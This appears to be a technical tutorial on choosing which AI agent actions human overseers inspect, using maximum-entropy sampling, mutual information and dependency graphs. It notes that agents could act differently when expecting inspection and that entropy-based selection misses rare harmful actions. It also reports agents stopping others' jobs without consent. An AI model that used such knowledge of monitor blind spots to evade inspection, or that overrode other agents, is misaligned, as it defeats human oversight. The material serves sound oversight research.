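# Choosing which AI agent actions to inspect: greedy maximum-entropy sampling on interaction networks

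## The inspection problem and the quantities used to state it

Maximum-entropy sampling is a method from the statistical design of experiments for choosing what to measure when many quantities vary together and an observer can measure only some of them. The observer measures the group whose combined outcome is hardest to predict and infers the rest. Statisticians first used the method to decide where to place measuring instruments. A similar problem now arises in overseeing AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, editing files and sending messages to one another.

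Suppose 200 agents maintain a company's software together. In each round, every agent takes one action, and the system logs it. For example, one agent edits a configuration file, another approves a change, and another restarts a server. The people responsible can read 20 of the 200 log entries before the next round begins. They want to choose the 20 that leave them least uncertain about the other 180.

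The numbers are invented but modest. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, coordinating through a shared database and code repository. An automated check screened the agents' commands and edits before they took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed everything the team did. Both were software, working at a rate that people could not match.

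Automated review does not remove the need for human readers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes that a language model sort the records and draft findings for a person to sign off, and warns that an auditor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of automated systems weakens the critical judgement that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on automation research from many fields, but it gives a reason to limit the budget to the number of records people can read carefully.

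### Actions on a dependency graph

The formal statement of the problem represents each action as a random variable, which has a finite list of possible values and a probability for each. The agents have already acted when the inspectors open the log, so the probabilities describe what the inspectors expect before reading, based on earlier rounds. V is the set of all 200 actions, A is the set the inspectors read, and V\A is the set they leave unread. The inspection budget, k, is the number of actions they can read, here 20.

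Reading one action helps predict another only if the two vary together, and there is good reason to expect that they do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that interaction among language models can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones, or overturn a model's own preference, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

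In a dependency graph, each node is an action, and an edge joins two actions that depend on each other directly. For example, one agent might write a patch, a second test it, and a third decide whether to deploy it after seeing only the test result. The graph then has edges between patch and test and between test and deployment, but none between patch and deployment. The patch and the deployment still vary together, but only through the test, so an inspector who knows the test result learns nothing more about the deployment by reading the patch. *Uncertainty reduction for stochastic processes on complex networks* (Radicchi and Castellano, 2017) uses the same convention, and its method for large systems relies on the graph being sparse, with few edges for each node.

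The dependency graph may differ from the graph of which agents message each other. Two agents that run on the same base model, or start from the same prompt, may act alike without exchanging any messages.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Two agents from the workflow are enough to show the quantities involved. Agent 1 either changes a shared configuration file or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Agent 2 restarts the server only after a change, and then only half the time. The joint probabilities are these:

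| | Agent 2 restarts | Agent 2 does not restart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 changes the file | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 leaves it alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Call agent 1's action X and agent 2's action Y. The entropy of an action measures how uncertain its outcome is. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An action with only one possible outcome has entropy zero, and an action with K possible values has at most log₂ K bits, which it reaches when all K are equally likely. Agent 1's choice is an even bet, so H(X) = 1 bit. Agent 2's choice is lopsided and therefore easier to guess: H(Y) = 0.811 bits.

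Joint entropy applies the same formula to combinations of values. Three combinations have positive probability here (0.25, 0.25 and 0.5), so H(X, Y) = 1.5 bits. This is less than the sum of the separate entropies, 1.811 bits, because each action gives some information about the other.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after someone has read X. It is calculated by finding the entropy of Y given each possible value of X, then averaging these entropies, weighted by the probability of each value. Half the time, the inspector reads that agent 1 left the file alone, which leaves no uncertainty about agent 2. Otherwise, agent 1 changed the file and a restart has probability 1/2, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average is H(Y | X) = 0.5 bits. Swapping X and Y in the calculation gives H(X | Y) = 0.689 bits.

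The word "average" matters in that definition because a single log entry can increase the inspector's uncertainty. Before reading anything, the inspector has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about agent 2. After learning that agent 1 changed the file, the inspector has 1 bit. However, the average uncertainty over all the entries the inspector might find cannot rise. Krause and Guestrin (2005) cite this property as the "information never hurts" principle in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*.

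Mutual information is the size of the average reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so starting from agent 1 gives the same answer, H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two actions are independent. All three quantities also apply to sets of actions.

### Why the most uncertain set is the one to read

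The inspectors want to minimize the residual entropy, H(V\A | A). Computing it directly seems awkward because it involves all 180 unread actions, but a short derivation removes them from the calculation.

Let a stand for the values of the actions in A, and u for the values of the unread actions. The probability of a complete outcome factors as

p(a, u) = p(a) × p(u | a).

Take the logarithm of both sides and change the sign, so that the product becomes a sum:

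−log₂ p(a, u) = −log₂ p(a) − log₂ p(u | a).

Now average over all complete outcomes, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the entropy of the whole system, the first term on the right becomes the entropy of the read actions, and the last term becomes the residual entropy:

H(V) = H(A) + H(V\A | A).

The joint entropy H(A) and the residual H(V\A | A) add up to H(V), which is the same whichever actions people read. The set A with the largest joint entropy therefore leaves the smallest residual. In the two-agent example, the total is 1.5 bits. An inspector with time for one entry should read agent 1's, which accounts for 1 bit and leaves 0.5, because reading agent 2's accounts for only 0.811 bits and leaves 0.689.

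Actions should be chosen by the joint entropy of the whole set, which can be far below the sum of their separate entropies. Suppose the 200 agents form ten teams of 20, and each team makes one yes-or-no choice with equal odds, which every member copies. Each action has 1 bit of entropy, so ranking actions individually cannot separate them. The whole system has only 10 bits. Inspecting all 20 members of one team accounts for 1 bit and leaves 9, while inspecting two members of each team leaves nothing unknown. If the 200 choices were instead independent, still with equal odds, they would have 200 bits of joint entropy, and inspecting any 20 would leave 180. Careful selection helps most when actions depend on each other strongly and unevenly.

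The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the graph, but it does assume that a reader learns the exact value of each action and that reading does not change H(V). A similar condition applies to experiments more generally. *Optimal observational scheduling framework for binary and multiple stellar systems* (2023) points out that picking the most uncertain observations is equivalent to learning the most about a model's unknown parameters only if the joint entropy of observations and parameters does not depend on the choice of experiment. Reading a finished log meets this condition, but the condition could fail if agents behaved differently when they expected inspection, because H(V) would then depend on A. Residual entropy is also a debatable objective, and Krause and Guestrin prefer a different one.

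### Origins, and the cost of an exact answer

In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much its data are expected to reduce entropy. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) notes that this quantity is now called mutual information. Shewry and Wynn introduced maximum-entropy sampling in 1987. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* credits them with introducing it as a design criterion for spatial models, and describes its later adoption for computer experiments, where each observation requires running a simulation. Sebastiani and Wynn's *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2000) extended the approach from spatial sampling to experiments that estimate the parameters of a statistical model, using the same split of a joint entropy into two parts.

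The principle defines the best set but gives no quick way to find it. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 actions from 200, and a computer that scored a billion sets per second would need roughly 51 billion years to score them all. Scoring even one set can take a lot of computation. The entropy of 20 actions is a sum over about a million joint outcomes if each action has two possible values, and over about 95 trillion if each has five. Radicchi and Castellano note that the computation needed for both the search and the scoring grows exponentially with the number of observed nodes.

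Better search algorithms help only up to a point. Lee, Queyranne and Ko (1995) proved that, for variables with a joint normal distribution, deciding whether any set of k variables reaches a given entropy is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) restate this theorem in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*. Normal variables are easier to work with in one respect, because a formula gives the entropy of any set of them directly from their covariances. For discrete variables, such as agents' actions, Krause and Guestrin report that even computing the conditional entropy is intractable in general, including on some graphs without loops.

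Exact solutions exist for some cases. *Recent Advances in Maximum-Entropy Sampling* (Fampa and Lee, 2025) surveys methods for normal variables that solve moderately sized problems by branch and bound, a search that discards whole families of sets after showing that none can beat the best one found so far. It also describes a fast exact algorithm for variables whose covariances link them in a single chain. But the problem remains NP-hard even when the only covariances are between one central variable and each of the others, so a sparse structure alone does not make the best set easy to find. Practitioners usually use greedy selection, which adds one action at a time.

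### Problems that look similar

Maximum-entropy sampling starts from a dependency graph and a set of probabilities that have already been estimated. Sampling an unknown network is a different problem, in which the aim, according to Radicchi and Castellano, is to learn properties such as the network's size or diameter. Inspectors who do not yet know which agents influence which others need to find out by other means, and errors in the graph will carry through to the entropies.

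Entropy measures how unpredictable an action is, regardless of harm, so the method does not detect bad agents. If the inspectors' model includes an agent that copies customer passwords to an outside address in every round, that agent's action has zero entropy, and reading it would tell the inspectors nothing new. This may be tolerable, since they already know about it. It is more troubling when the model wrongly treats an agent as always harmless, because that agent's action also has zero entropy and the method gains nothing by selecting it. Even an action that the model gives a 1 percent chance of being harmful, and otherwise treats as routine, has only 0.08 bits of entropy, while a harmless action with two equally likely outcomes has 1 bit. Finding a single saboteur requires a score that accounts for what an action would do.

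Active learning, a branch of machine learning, is closer. An active learning algorithm chooses which examples people should label to train a model that predicts the remaining labels in the case at hand. Maximum-entropy sampling starts with a model and makes a choice that is good on average over every outcome the system might produce, so the inspectors can fix their 20 entries before opening the log. They lose nothing by doing so for normal variables with known covariances, because Krause and colleagues show that the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the values the instruments return. For agents' actions, fixing the list in advance can waste time. In the two-agent example, an inspector who reads that agent 1 left the file alone knows that agent 2's entry is not worth opening, and could spend the time elsewhere if the list were not fixed.

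Using the method on the 200-agent workflow requires knowing when greedy selection comes close to the best possible set of 20, and whether human overseers of AI agents should spend their time reading the set it finds. Mathematical proofs and experiments on sensors and networks largely answer the first question but provide much less evidence on the second. Krause and colleagues chose positions for temperature and rainfall sensors, and Radicchi and Castellano simulated magnetism and epidemics on networks, so applying their results to AI agents needs separate support.

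## Deciding what "best predicted" should mean

Residual entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty that remains after people read part of a log. It is a reasonable measure of success, but inspectors might instead care about how many of their guesses are wrong, or about predicting one outcome, such as whether tonight's software release works. These aims can require reading different log entries, so inspectors need to choose one before running any selection algorithm.

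Four aims recur in the literature. Maximizing the joint entropy of the inspected actions, H(A), minimizes the residual entropy. Another aim is the mutual information between the inspected and uninspected actions,

I(A; V\A) = H(V\A) − H(V\A | A),

which measures how much the reading improves predictions of the entries nobody reads. Unlike joint entropy, it gives no credit for resolving the inspected actions themselves. Inspectors can also name a set of target variables, T, and maximize I(A; T), the information their reading gives about those targets. T may include facts that no log entry records, such as whether an outsider has stolen a password.

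The remaining aim is to minimize the expected number of wrong guesses. For each uninspected action, people guess the most probable value given what they have read, so the chance of error is one minus that value's probability. The expected number of wrong guesses is the sum of these chances over all uninspected actions, averaged over what the reading might reveal.

### A coin and three copies

These aims can conflict with only four agents, when people have time to read one action. One agent, the coin, chooses between two actions with equal probability and independently of the others, so its action has 1 bit of entropy. The other three, B1, B2 and B3, run from the same prompt and always act alike. They take the usual action with probability 0.7 and an unusual one with probability 0.3. Each copy's action has 0.881 bits of entropy, and so do the three actions together, because reading one reveals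 the other two.

| Measure | Read the coin | Read B1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy (inspected action) | 1 bit | 0.881 bits | Coin |
| Residual entropy | 0.881 bits | 1 bit | Coin |
| Mutual information with uninspected actions | 0 bits | 0.881 bits | B1 |
| Expected number of wrong guesses | 0.9 | 0.5 | B1 |
| Probability of at least one wrong guess | 0.3 | 0.5 | Coin |

Reading the coin reveals nothing about the copies. The best guess for each copy is the usual action, which is wrong with probability 0.3, so the expected number of wrong guesses is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Reading B1 instead reveals what B2 and B3 did and leaves only the coin to guess, so the expected number of wrong guesses is 0.5.

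Each answer is right for its own aim. Joint entropy counts the copies' behaviour as one unknown because a single fact would settle it, while the number of wrong guesses counts it as three because one mistaken belief about the copies makes three entries wrong. Whether the aims disagree depends on the number of copies. With a single copy, reading the coin would leave 0.3 expected wrong guesses and reading the copy would leave 0.5, so reading the coin is better for both aims. With two copies, the figures are 0.6 and 0.5, so reading a copy leaves fewer expected wrong guesses, but reading the coin is still better for reducing joint entropy.

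The best choice also depends on what counts as a wrong guess. If one mistake in the log is as bad as three, reading the coin is the better choice. The log is then wrong only when the three copies are guessed wrong together, which has probability 0.3, whereas leaving the coin unread would make the log wrong half the time.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, identified a task for which bits are exactly the right measure. Suppose that after reading, people must state a probability for every possible outcome, and they receive a penalty of −log₂ q, called the log loss, where q is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Their best strategy is to state what they believe, and their average penalty is then the remaining entropy. Tuisov proved that, under log loss, the value of an observation equals the information it gives about the target. A forecaster of the whole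 four-agent log would have an average log loss of 0.881 bits after reading the coin and 1 bit after reading B1. Under other penalties, including a count of wrong guesses, the value of an observation generally does not equal the information it gives.

When people can read two entries, the mutual information between inspected and uninspected actions can be the same for a good pair and a worse one. Reading the coin and B1 leaves nothing unknown, while reading B1 and B2 gives no information about the coin, yet both pairs have 0.881 bits of mutual information with the remaining entries. Inspecting an action that is independent of all the others never raises this measure, however uncertain that action is.

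### Evidence from sensor networks

Krause and Guestrin argued in 2005 that joint entropy only indirectly measures how well a sensor network serves its purpose, and they tested this on temperature readings from a research lab. They divided the lab into overlapping regions and tried to predict each region's mean temperature, sorted into bands of three degrees Celsius. Using five days of readings, they chose some groups of sensors to maximize information about the regional means and others to maximize joint entropy. On the following two days, five sensors chosen for information predicted the means more accurately than any group of up to 20 chosen for entropy.

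Their other dataset came from 77 traffic detectors on highways around San Francisco, and the task was to predict the lowest speed in each region. Sensors chosen for information again predicted better. The researchers also calculated that randomly chosen sets gave slightly more information about the regional variables, on average, than sets chosen by greedy entropy selection.

The results show that the two aims diverge on real data, but not that greedy selection fails at maximizing entropy. Both tests scored predictions of regional quantities, which the information criterion targets directly and joint entropy does not account for.

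The greedy rules make the difference concrete. To raise joint entropy fastest, one adds the sensor X with the largest H(X | A), where A is the set already chosen. To gain the most information about a set of hidden variables U, such as the regional means, one adds the sensor with the largest

H(X | A) − H(X | U).

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the sensor that would remain even if U were known, which is noise with respect to U. A faulty sensor that returns random numbers has a large H(X | A), so greedy entropy selection picks it early. The information rule gives this sensor a score of zero because the two terms are equal.

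Logs of agents' actions can contain the same kind of noise. Suppose an agent names a temporary file by picking at random from eight names. If the inspectors record the name as the action's value, the action has 3 bits of entropy and outranks every yes-or-no decision in the log. If they record only that the agent created a temporary file, the action has zero entropy. So what joint entropy measures depends partly on how people group actions into values.

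Krause and colleagues studied another source of waste, the tendency of entropy selection to place sensors at the edges of a field. Readings are hardest to predict from one another when the sensors are far apart, so greedy entropy selection pushes sensors towards the boundary. A sensor there gives information about the area around it, but part of that area lies outside the field. They instead used the mutual information between chosen and unchosen locations, which William Caselton and James Zidek proposed in 1984. Its greedy rule adds the location y with the largest H(y | A) − H(y | rest), where "rest" means all the other unchosen locations. The second term is small when a location's neighbours predict it well, so the rule favours central positions.

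They compared entropy and mutual information on 46 temperature sensors in a lab and on daily rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. Mutual information gave lower prediction errors in almost all the temperature comparisons. On the rainfall data, entropy often needed several extra sensors to reach the same accuracy. Mutual information also led in nearly all comparisons of log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to the readings that occur. These results are consistent with the identity behind maximum-entropy sampling, because that identity concerns averages under the model's own probabilities and the test readings came from later days.

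In a dependency graph, the counterpart of a location near a wall is an action with few or weak edges, which is hard to predict from the other actions. Whether reading such an action wastes effort depends on whether the inspected entries themselves matter. In a building, nobody needs the temperature at the exact points where the sensors hang, which are a negligible part of the space. In an agent log, the inspected actions are part of what people want to know, and people can learn what an isolated action was only by reading it.

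Krause and colleagues recount that Caselton and Zidek both later published work, with other co-authors, that argued against mutual information when the observed locations hold a significant share of the total uncertainty. Inspecting 20 actions out of 200 is such a case. If the actions are independent and equally uncertain, any 20 hold a tenth of the total, and dependence can only increase the share that the best 20 hold. Caselton's group also objected that mutual information requires an accurate model of every location, while joint entropy requires one only for the locations selected. Krause and colleagues answered that statisticians had since become good at estimating spatial models. Inspectors who have seen only a few rounds of a new agent workflow cannot rely on that answer.

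### Information about named targets

People who know what they want to find out can ignore the rest of the log. Ponte, Fampa and Lee (2026), in *The hyper-scaled NLP bound for maximum-entropy remote sampling*, studied this version of the problem for variables with a joint normal distribution. In maximum-entropy remote sampling, an observer can measure some variables but wants to know about others that are out of reach. Because mutual information is symmetric, the aim can take the form

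I(A; T) = H(A) − H(A | T).

The first term favours uncertain observations, and the second subtracts the part of their uncertainty unrelated to the targets. For normal variables, each entropy depends on the log determinant of a covariance matrix, so the objective is a difference between two log determinants.

Statisticians introduced the problem in 1998, and a 2001 paper proved it NP-hard. Ponte and colleagues describe it as "largely neglected for the last 25 years", even though ordinary maximum-entropy sampling is a special case of it. One reason for the neglect is that branch and bound needs an upper limit on how well any set in a family of sets could do, and such limits are much harder to derive when one term is subtracted from another. Their paper supplies tighter limits, but these rely on the normal distribution and do not transfer to agents' actions. The formula for I(A; T) also holds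 for discrete variables.

In the four-agent example, naming a target can determine whether to read the coin or a copy. If people want to know whether a server went down and only the coin's action affects it, they need to read the coin, since they would learn nothing about the server from a copy. Reading a copy is the better choice if they want to know which version of the prompt the three copies received, because the coin's action is unrelated to the prompt.

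When there are too many targets to list, people can measure how much a reading reveals, on average, about a randomly drawn target. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. They pointed out that the usual method, which seeks information about the model's parameters, can favour examples of little relevance to the predictions users need. They instead maximized the expected information about the label of a randomly drawn test case, which improved predictions across a range of datasets. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes the same quantity as a way to choose data.

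Inspectors could adapt the idea by weighting each action by its importance and drawing the target according to those weights. With equal weights on the four agents, reading the coin gives an average of 0.25 bits about the target, and reading B1 gives 0.661 bits. Reading the coin is better only when the coin carries more than about 47 percent of the total weight.

Information can still be a poor guide when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Tuisov's example has two independent facts, one a fair coin and the other true with a small probability. If that probability is 0.1, reading the coin gives 1 bit and reading the rare fact gives 0.469 bits, so a rule based on information selects the coin. But if a mistake about the rare fact does 1 unit of harm and a mistake about the coin does 0.01, reading the coin prevents 0.005 units of harm on average and reading the rare fact prevents 0.1,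 20 times as much. Tuisov proved that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

The reverse error has a limit. If an observation gives I nats of information about the target (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the loss depends only on the decision and the target, then the observation lowers the expected loss by at most L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss. Inspecting an action that gives 0.02 bits about the target can lower the expected loss by at most about 8 percent of L. That justifies skipping the action when L is modest but not when L is catastrophic, so rare harmful actions need separate treatment.

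### What the alternatives cost

Joint entropy is monotone, meaning that adding an action never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that an action adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best possible value depends on these properties. The other aims lack at least one of them.

Krause and Guestrin used the logical operation XOR to show that information about a target can violate submodularity. Suppose two agents vote yes or no, independently and with equal odds, and a third agent raises an alarm exactly when they disagree. If the alarm is the target, either vote alone gives no information about it, but both together give 1 bit, so the second vote adds more than the first.

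This can make a greedy rule choose badly. Suppose the inspectors can read two entries, and another candidate is a noisy record that gives 0.1 bits about the alarm. Greedy selection takes the noisy record first because each vote alone gives zero bits. Adding either vote then gives no more information, so the final pair gives 0.1 bits, while the two votes together would have given 1 bit.

The problem also arises outside yes-or-no logic. Krause and colleagues give an example with three normal variables in which one variable is independent of the target, and so useless on its own, but measuring it after another variable lowers the target's variance from 1.5 to 1.

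Krause and Guestrin proved that information about a set of hidden variables U is submodular and monotone if the candidate observations are independent of one another once U is known. The votes don't meet this condition, because someone who knows that the alarm sounded can infer one vote from the other. The condition could hold for agents that share a prompt but never communicate, with the version of the prompt as U, but it generally would not hold for agents that read one another's messages.

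Information-based selection can still work well when the condition is violated, although the guarantee no longer applies. Krause and Guestrin violated the condition by adding direct links between neighbouring temperature sensors, and selection still brought the prediction error below 20 percent, which it had not done with the simpler model.

Mutual information between inspected and uninspected actions has a different defect. It is submodular but not monotone, because it starts at zero, rises as people read more, and returns to zero when no uninspected actions remain. Its greedy rule also takes more computation, because the term H(y | rest) involves nearly every other action. Krause and colleagues found that entropy was the fastest to optimize of the criteria they timed.

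Aims based on decisions are the hardest to optimize greedily. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows this with a small example. A person must classify something as one of two equally likely types. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and declining to answer scores 0. Each of two independent clues points to the correct type with probability 3/4. Acting on one clue scores 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0 on average, no better than declining. With both clues, the person answers only when the clues agree. Both clues are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the average score is 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375. A greedy rule assigns no value to either clue at the first step, although the two together are worth 0.375.

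The expected number of wrong guesses has the same flaw. With two votes and an alarm, someone who has read nothing expects 1.5 wrong guesses. Reading one vote lowers this number by 0.5, to 1, and then reading the other lowers it by 1, to 0.

These values are also hard to compute. The 2014 paper proved that calculating the decision-theoretic value of a set of observations is #P-complete, as hard as counting every solution to a difficult logic puzzle, even in a naive Bayes model, where all the observations depend on a single hidden variable. The paper gives efficient exact algorithms for variables that form a chain, and these cover the expected number of wrong guesses, but few agent workflows have such a simple structure.

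### Choosing an aim

The choice of aim depends partly on how the findings will be used. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out that choosing a measure of uncertainty implicitly assumes a certain kind of decision, made by someone who uses the evidence optimally. Inspectors often pass their findings to someone who instead follows a fixed procedure, in which case extra information can do harm.

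Suppose an engineer rolls back a software release whenever the probability of a fault reaches 20 percent, and that a needless rollback and an uncorrected fault each count as a loss of 1. Before any inspection the probability is 10 percent, so the engineer leaves the release alone and the expected loss is 0.1. An inspection will either clear the release, with probability 2/3, or raise the probability of a fault to 30 percent. In the second case the engineer rolls back, and the rollback is needless 70 percent of the time. The expected loss with the inspection is 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.23, more than double the loss without it. Iqbal and Rainforth proved that, for procedures based on the reader's updated probabilities, more information never hurts exactly when the expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that replacing one belief with a spread of more definite beliefs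 must never raise the average loss, a condition the engineer's threshold violates.

Inspectors should first write down who will use the findings and which mistakes would do the most harm. If a fixed procedure will act on the findings, they should simulate it and compare selections by the resulting losses. If the decision depends on a few facts they can name, they should maximize information about those facts and check whether the candidate actions are independent given them. If all wrong guesses are about equally harmful, the expected number of wrong guesses is the right score, even though greedy selection has no general guarantee for it. Mutual information between inspected and uninspected actions suits cases where the inspected actions matter only as evidence about a much larger uninspected set.

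Joint entropy is the sensible default when people want an account of the whole log and count an entry as known once they have read it. They should first merge values whose differences do not matter, so that random file names do not use up the budget. After choosing a set, they should calculate how many wrong guesses it leaves. If most come from a few groups of agents that act alike, as with the three copies, people should read one member of each group before isolated actions.

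## Estimating how the agents' actions depend on each other

Whichever aim the inspectors choose, they need to estimate the probabilities used to calculate it from earlier rounds. They cannot estimate a probability for every combined outcome, since 200 yes-or-no actions have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ of them. A workable model contains only a short list of values for each action, a graph of the direct dependencies, and tables showing how often each value and each pair of values occurs.

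### Turning a log into variables

An agent log is a stream of events rather than a table. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running a team in which each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. A new item in the queue triggers the agent to call tools, edit shared files and send messages to other agents' queues. Such an agent may make three tool calls in one run and forty in the next, so "the tester's fifth tool call" does not refer to the same choice in every run.

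Inspectors therefore need to define actions that recur, such as the reviewer's verdict on a patch or the tester's decision to pass a build. Each action also needs a value for "did nothing". *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave teams of 4 to 16 agents a shared computing budget. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in the smallest teams to 10 percent in the largest for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. A model without a value for inaction would leave out most of the agents in the largest teams.

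Free text needs to be sorted into categories. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read each transcript and record yes-or-no facts, such as whether any agent tested the finished program and whether agents who found a problem fixed it or ignored it. This is practical for large logs, but the model may misread similar entries in the same way, which would make the agents' actions look more dependent on each other than they are. People should therefore check a sample of its labels.

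Fewer categories also make estimation easier. A table for two actions has 25 cells if each action has five possible values and 900 if each has thirty, so the same number of past rounds gives more observations per cell, on average, in the smaller table.

### Drawing the first graph

An edge is plausible wherever the log shows that one agent read something another wrote, such as a message, a file or a calendar entry, or that two agents drew on the same limited resource.

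Messages alone are a poor guide to how agents' actions depend on each other. In the basic team that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, a project manager handed a subtask to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. A graph of handoffs therefore has eight edges, none of them between coders. But all nine agents worked in the same folder, where one coder's file could change what another coder did next.

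Paliskara and colleagues tested teams with no message channel. In a simulated clinic, agents could read shared patient notes and a shared calendar. For four of the five models tested, teams without messaging did at least as well there as teams that could send messages. Stopping another agent's job also changes what that agent can do, even if no one sends a message. In the computing-budget task, some models' agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

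A shared resource is often easier to represent as its own node. If sixteen agents draw on one budget, joining every pair of agents takes 120 edges, while joining each agent to a node for the remaining budget takes 16.

The result is still only a guess at the dependency graph, so inspectors have to test it against data. An agent may ignore a message, which leaves an edge where there is no dependence, and two agents may act alike without ever exchanging anything.

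### Estimating entropies from a limited number of rounds

The simplest estimate of entropy, called the plug-in estimate, puts the frequency of each value in T past rounds into the entropy formula. It fails badly for the joint entropy of many actions because T rounds contain at most T different combined outcomes, which limits the estimate to log₂ T bits. With 1,000 rounds the limit is 9.97 bits, but twenty independent yes-or-no actions with equal odds have a joint entropy of 20 bits. A greedy rule that used this estimate would choose its first few actions sensibly, but as the estimate approached the limit, every remaining action would appear to add almost nothing.

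Radicchi and Castellano avoid the ceiling by building the joint entropy from the entropies of single actions and pairs. Each pairwise term can reach log₂ T, so the total for twenty actions can reach 20 log₂ T, or 199 bits with 1,000 rounds. That is well above 46 bits, the maximum entropy of twenty actions with five values each. They used at least 1,000 simulated outcomes for each system, and 100,000 for one model of how infections spread.

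Pairwise estimates have smaller errors of their own. The plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low on average, by about (K − 1)/2T nats for an action with K values, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves. Mutual information errs in the other direction. Its plug-in estimate is too high by about

(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2T ln 2) bits,

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of values of the two actions. Two independent actions with five values each will therefore appear to share about 0.12 bits after 100 rounds and 0.012 bits after 1,000.

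Subtracting this amount, known as the Miller–Madow correction, helps only when data are plentiful. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction averaged 0.114 bits when samples were plentiful relative to the number of cells. When samples were scarce, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives the general rule that the plug-in estimate is reliable in the worst case only when samples greatly outnumber categories, which for a pair of actions are the cells of the joint table.

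Two hundred actions form 19,900 pairs, so even a test that wrongly flags only 1 percent of independent pairs would add 199 false edges if all the actions were independent. To set a threshold for a pair, inspectors can repeatedly shuffle the rounds of one action, which destroys any real link with the other, and recalculate the mutual information each time. The pair should get an edge only if its original mutual information exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, and the cutoff should be stricter when more pairs are tested.

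Rare values cause a different error. A value with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 rounds. The plug-in estimate then gives it probability zero, and an action that could do harm looks perfectly predictable. Adding a small number to the count of every possible value prevents this, although how much to add is a judgement.

The rounds should also come from separate runs of the whole team. Testing agents one at a time can give the wrong probabilities even for single actions. Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to build a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for those built by a single agent.

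One long run cannot replace many short ones for estimating dependence. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads each day. After a warning that other drivers might switch, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto one road, and all ten simulated populations stayed that way through round 100. In a log of one such population, the agents' choices hardly vary, so their estimated entropy is low. If the crowded road differs from run to run, however, the agents' choices are uncertain before a run begins and strongly dependent on each other, which only comparing runs can reveal.

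### Two tests of the graph

Radicchi and Castellano give two ways to check whether a graph matches the data. The neighbour test asks whether actions joined by an edge depend on each other. It averages

H(i) − H(i | j)

over all edges i–j. This is the average mutual information between neighbours.

The path test asks whether a middle action accounts for the link between the two actions on either side of it. It averages

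H(i | m) + H(j | m) − H(i, j | m)

over all paths i–m–j. Each term is the information that i and j still share once m is known. If the patch affects deployment only through the test result, the term for that path is zero.

Suppose an agent makes a yes-or-no choice with equal odds, a second agent copies it 90 percent of the time, and a third copies the second equally often. The neighbour test gives 0.531 bits and the path test gives zero. We expect this pattern when the graph is a tree and represents the dependence correctly.

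With real data, neither result will be exactly zero, because estimates of mutual information are biased upward. The remedy is to recalculate both tests with more and more rounds and see where the values settle.

| Neighbour test | Path test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Neighbours are nearly independent, so these edges add little |
| Levels off above zero | Falls towards zero | The graph accounts for the dependence along its paths |
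| Levels off above zero | Levels off above zero | Something besides the middle action links the two ends |

The path test needs more data than the neighbour test because it divides the rounds among the values of the middle action. With five values per action and 1,000 rounds, its bias is about 0.058 bits, five times that of the neighbour test. The neighbour test covers only pairs joined by an edge, so inspectors should calculate the same quantity for the other pairs to find dependencies missing from the graph.

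Radicchi and Castellano ran both tests on a tree of 100 nodes. A standard model of magnetism passed both: neighbours were dependent, and the middle node of a path accounted for the dependence between the nodes at its ends. A standard epidemic model and a model of a spreading cascade failed the path test.

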